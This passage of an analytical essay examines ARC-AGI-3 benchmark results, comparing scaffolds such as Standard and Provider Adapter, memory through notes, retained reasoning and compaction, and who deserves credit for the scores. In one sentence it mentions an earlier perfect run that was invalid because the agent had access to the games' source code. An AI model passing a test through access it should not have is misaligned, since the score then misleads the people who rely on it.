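| GPT-5.6 Sol | Two changed settings | Public | OpenAI | 38.3% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Kepler | Public | Wu | 95.97% | $1,312 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | ARC Prize | 30.16% | not given |
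| Claude Opus 5 | AVO | Public | NVIDIA | 100% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | Strands | Public | Strands Agents | 99.95% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | Kepler | Public | Wu | 100% | $778 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | ARC Prize | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | ARC Prize | 99.9% | $18,817 |

The two Astra runs are the only pair in which an outside tester gave one model the same unpublished games with different scaffolds. Claude Opus 5's score rose more, from 30 to 100 per cent, but the games changed along with the scaffold. NVIDIA also used a different reasoning setting and warns that the difference in scores does not measure what AVO contributed.

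The perfect public scores may not measure learning on first contact either. In Wu's procedure, the agent explores a game and writes a program of moves, then a script plays the scored attempt with no model involved. The scored levels for Claude Opus 5 took 7,292 moves, but the logs contain at least 13,688. ARC Prize's official runs, by contrast, count exploration. An earlier perfect run of Wu's was invalid because the agent had access to the games' source code. Kepler's two final boards have 50 results, one for each model on each game, and 48 are perfect, so Wu concludes that a public score alone has limited value for telling systems apart.

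NVIDIA reports 6,624 moves for AVO. Wu says published accounts of such systems don't give enough detail to compare their move counts with his. The 100 per cent scores therefore show that a system can work out how to play every public game well, but they are much weaker evidence than Astra's of how efficiently it learns a new game.

### Whether the Standard scaffold changed

The July and September scores can be compared fairly only if the scaffold stayed the same between them. ARC Prize changed it earlier, in June. It had originally told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, but it noticed that GPT and Gemini models still replied with only a move, leaving no notes for later turns. It therefore added the line "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply". It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000.

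In July, OpenAI wrote that the official scaffold kept past moves and short notes but discarded private reasoning, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) describes the 21 September version of the scaffold in nearly the same way. The code may also have changed in smaller ways, but the main change in September was that ARC Prize began to report a second scaffold alongside the first.

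GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent can therefore be roughly compared with Astra's 62.7, and most of that increase probably comes from the better model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including the site's own, instead compared 7.8 with 99.9.

### Two kinds of memory

Suppose a model playing cd82 reasons privately that the bucket must face left before it dips, then replies only with the name of a key. Under Standard, the next request contains the grid and the reply but not the reasoning, so the model has to work out the plan again. It can avoid this by writing the plan in its visible reply.

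The record of past grids does not last long either. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters can hold at most about 42 grids, while a hard level can take hundreds of moves.

Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests (OpenAI calls this retained reasoning). When the conversation grows too long, it uses compaction instead of dropping the oldest part. When OpenAI made the same two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model also produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

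Astra had memory under both scaffolds. Standard kept its recent moves and any notes it wrote, while Provider Adapter kept its reasoning and a summary. The 37-point gap therefore measures the difference between two kinds of memory, and Astra might have scored far below 62.7 per cent without any memory.

ARC Prize changed both parts at once, but Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort give a clue about which mattered.

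| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With effort set to "none", there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet Provider Adapter still added more than 60 points. Unless the model still reasons privately at that setting, most of the gain must come from compaction or another difference between the scaffolds. Under Standard, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps, without private reasoning, it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which Standard keeps. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

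In October, Lencevicius tested combinations of the parts on four games with another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Provider Adapter beat Standard by 63 points. Replacing dropped turns with summaries, without inviting the model to take notes, closed 43 per cent of that gap. Summaries plus the invitation closed 86 per cent, and summaries plus retained reasoning closed all of it. So ordinary notes provided much of the benefit of retained reasoning, at least for this model. Each combination had only one run per game, so these percentages are rough.

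Lencevicius also tested when a lost record matters. A low-cost model, gpt-6-luna, saw a fact and later had to pick it from ten options. With its full history, it was right in all 200 cases. It was also right every time when the scaffold had dropped the fact but the model could look it up. When it could not look the fact up, it was right 15 times, about what guessing would give. Inviting it to take notes raised success to only 28.5 per cent, because it had kept the fact in its notes in just 21.5 per cent of cases. Whenever the notes contained the fact, the model used it correctly, so its main weakness was in deciding what to write down.

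A player of ARC-AGI-3 can often recover a forgotten rule by repeating an experiment, but every repeated move lowers the score. Forgetting can also cost money, because providers charge less for text that repeats the beginning of the previous request, and dropping the oldest turns changes that beginning. In Lencevicius's test with gpt-6-luna, this made the scaffold that dropped old turns 2.9 to 4 times as expensive, although it used fewer tokens. This may partly explain why Astra's lower-scoring run cost more than its higher-scoring one. Even the cheaper run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted.

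None of these runs tests memory over weeks, since the games were designed to take people about 20 minutes each. Astra's result is good evidence that a scaffold can supply the memory needed within one task, but it doesn't show whether notes and summaries would be enough for a year of related jobs.

### Weaker models with the same scaffolds

Retained reasoning and compaction, the two settings that helped Astra, did not make every model good at the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent with both, far below Astra. It did so even though it played the public games, on which it had done better than on the semi-private ones.

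A scaffold that supplies more can raise a weaker model's score further. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold that gives the model a memory system and guidance on building a world model. In a two-hour run on the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1 per cent with this scaffold, compared with 13.3 per cent in ARC Prize's run. The older GPT-5.5 scored 50.2 per cent with the same scaffold, compared with 0.43 per cent in ARC Prize's run on the semi-private games. The scaffold evidently helped the older model a great deal, but GPT-5.5 still scored well below GPT-5.6 Sol.

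A scaffold can also help with one game but not another. Before the test came out, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games and then tried them on the rest. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without the harness.

A strong model can also pass memory to a weak one. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* reports that a small model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 when it received notes from a stronger model. This is a software vendor's own claim. A model with good notes may also not need to discover the rules, so the result is better evidence that a weak model can use rules than that it can find them.

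### What the replays show

ARC Prize records every move, so researchers can see where a run goes wrong. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff collected 160 replays and reasoning traces, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common failures.

In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but never turned this into a useful rule. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped the bucket in paint. It never worked out that it should turn the bucket before dipping it, so it scored zero.

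Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as a version of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks.

A model could also complete a level while misunderstanding the game. In the game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but the model kept clicking on the targets. As with the network that predicted orbits without the law of gravity, its theory worked only until conditions changed.

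Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but it kept returning to other possibilities and did not make a plan.

These look like failures of causal reasoning and composition, but poor memory may have contributed. Both models seem to have played with a scaffold that discarded their private reasoning, before ARC Prize began inviting models to take notes. OpenAI says the same settings caused much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion. GPT-5.5 later scored 50.2 per cent with a different scaffold, which supports this explanation, since a model that could not form rules at all would be unlikely to have solved so much. But the new scaffold also guided the model towards building a world model, so memory alone may not explain the improvement.

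Interpretations of replays can also be unreliable. In its first analysis, ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the mirrored movement in a game called ar25 by step 4. In a June thread, ARC Prize reported that the same model needed 136 moves on the first level and never stated the rule. These may be different runs, but ARC Prize does not explain the discrepancy.

Newer models do state their rules. ARC Prize reports that within the first five frames of ar25, Claude Opus 4.8 worked out that two objects were mirror images across a particular column, and completed the level in 24 moves. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections.

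Astra invented a shorthand for each game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. Another records which cell to click to rotate or lengthen a part. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human on 96 per cent of levels.

### Is this causal modelling?

The notes about controls are explicit knowledge of interventions, because they record what each action will change. But many of the published notes record positions and plans instead of causes. ARC Prize also did not test whether Astra would play differently if a note were altered, the way Li and colleagues tested the Othello network by altering its activity. Astra played efficiently, so it very likely had a good model of the games, but the notes may not have contained all of it.

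Tools can make such a model more complete. ARC Prize also tested Astra inside *PRO-LONG*'s scaffold, where it could run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what happened. These programs are a clear case of explicit causal modelling, although Astra and the scaffold produced them together.

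Explicit simulators do not seem to be necessary for these games, since AVO completed all the public ones without a special layer for building simulators. Comparing agents with and without simulators does not necessarily show what happens without memory, because an agent without a simulator may still have memory. *Tycho* (2026) describes an agent that writes its world model as code, and notes that even the runs without such a model receive a lasting record of the game.

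Astra came up with its own shorthand in the Standard runs, where the instructions said only that it could carry context forward, so its ability to model games this way must have come from training. It is less clear whether developers trained for that ability deliberately. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that they could train models on large numbers of similar games, as may have happened with the earlier puzzles. Astra can't have memorised the answers to the semi-private games, but it could still have practised the format.

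The games are also easier than many causal problems because their rules involve no chance and the player can intervene any number of times. None of them requires inferring causes from past records alone, as the kidney stone hospital had to. ARC Prize says that the games lack the complexity of the real world and that it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

### Who deserves the credit

In April, ARC Prize said that its official leaderboard would exclude scaffolds built for the test. The rule covers scaffolds that contain knowledge of the public games and those designed for ARC-AGI-3 in general, even if the designer only chose which tools to include. ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the scaffold. The Duke harness is evidence for this rule, because most of its benefit seems to depend on what its designers knew about particular games.

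NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up programs for graphics chips, and Strands offers its toolkit to ordinary developers, but both teams had to add parts to these general scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3. NVIDIA based some of its interface on VISTA, another system for the same games. The Strands runner saves every grid to a file and prompts the agent for a list of moves. These additions may not contain the rules of any game, and the Strands agent wrote 734 scripts itself. So the scaffold supplied the record and the means to compute with it, but the model still had to work out the rules.

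OpenAI's argument concerns scaffolds that a model has learned to use. OpenAI says its models keep their private reasoning and continue from summaries during training, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex, so testing them without these features puts them in unfamiliar conditions. The comparison with people is also a good argument for letting models keep their reasoning. ARC Prize's policy is to give human and AI test-takers the same procedure as far as possible, and the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

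ARC Prize replies that companies offer different features, so only a shared scaffold allows a direct comparison of models. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's case. He still objected to scaffolds made for the test, but allowed general settings that are open to all users, provided the tester reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result under separate labels.

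The Provider Adapter uses documented features, according to The Next Web, and Lencevicius ran it with a Google model. It is therefore misleading to object that rival developers cannot use it, as some critics do, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A better objection is that testers cannot see the reasoning it preserves, whereas a note in Astra's shorthand can show an outsider what the model remembered.

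The credit probably can't be divided exactly between the model and the scaffold, because each makes the other more useful. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 72 points from the scaffold in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, but replacing it with GPT-5.5 inside that scaffold lowered the score by 35 points. The boundary between model and scaffold also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that step-by-step reasoning began as a way for outsiders to prompt a model, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. The foundation expects the best general scaffolds to be built into models too.

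Retained reasoning is partly on both sides of that boundary. Its record is stored outside the weights, like Otto's notebook, but training put the skill of using it into the weights. Neither the 99.9 per cent nor the 62.7 per cent measures what Astra's weights could do alone, because Astra relied on written notes even for the lower score. Someone who thinks that memory has to be inside the network would therefore have the same objection to both scores.
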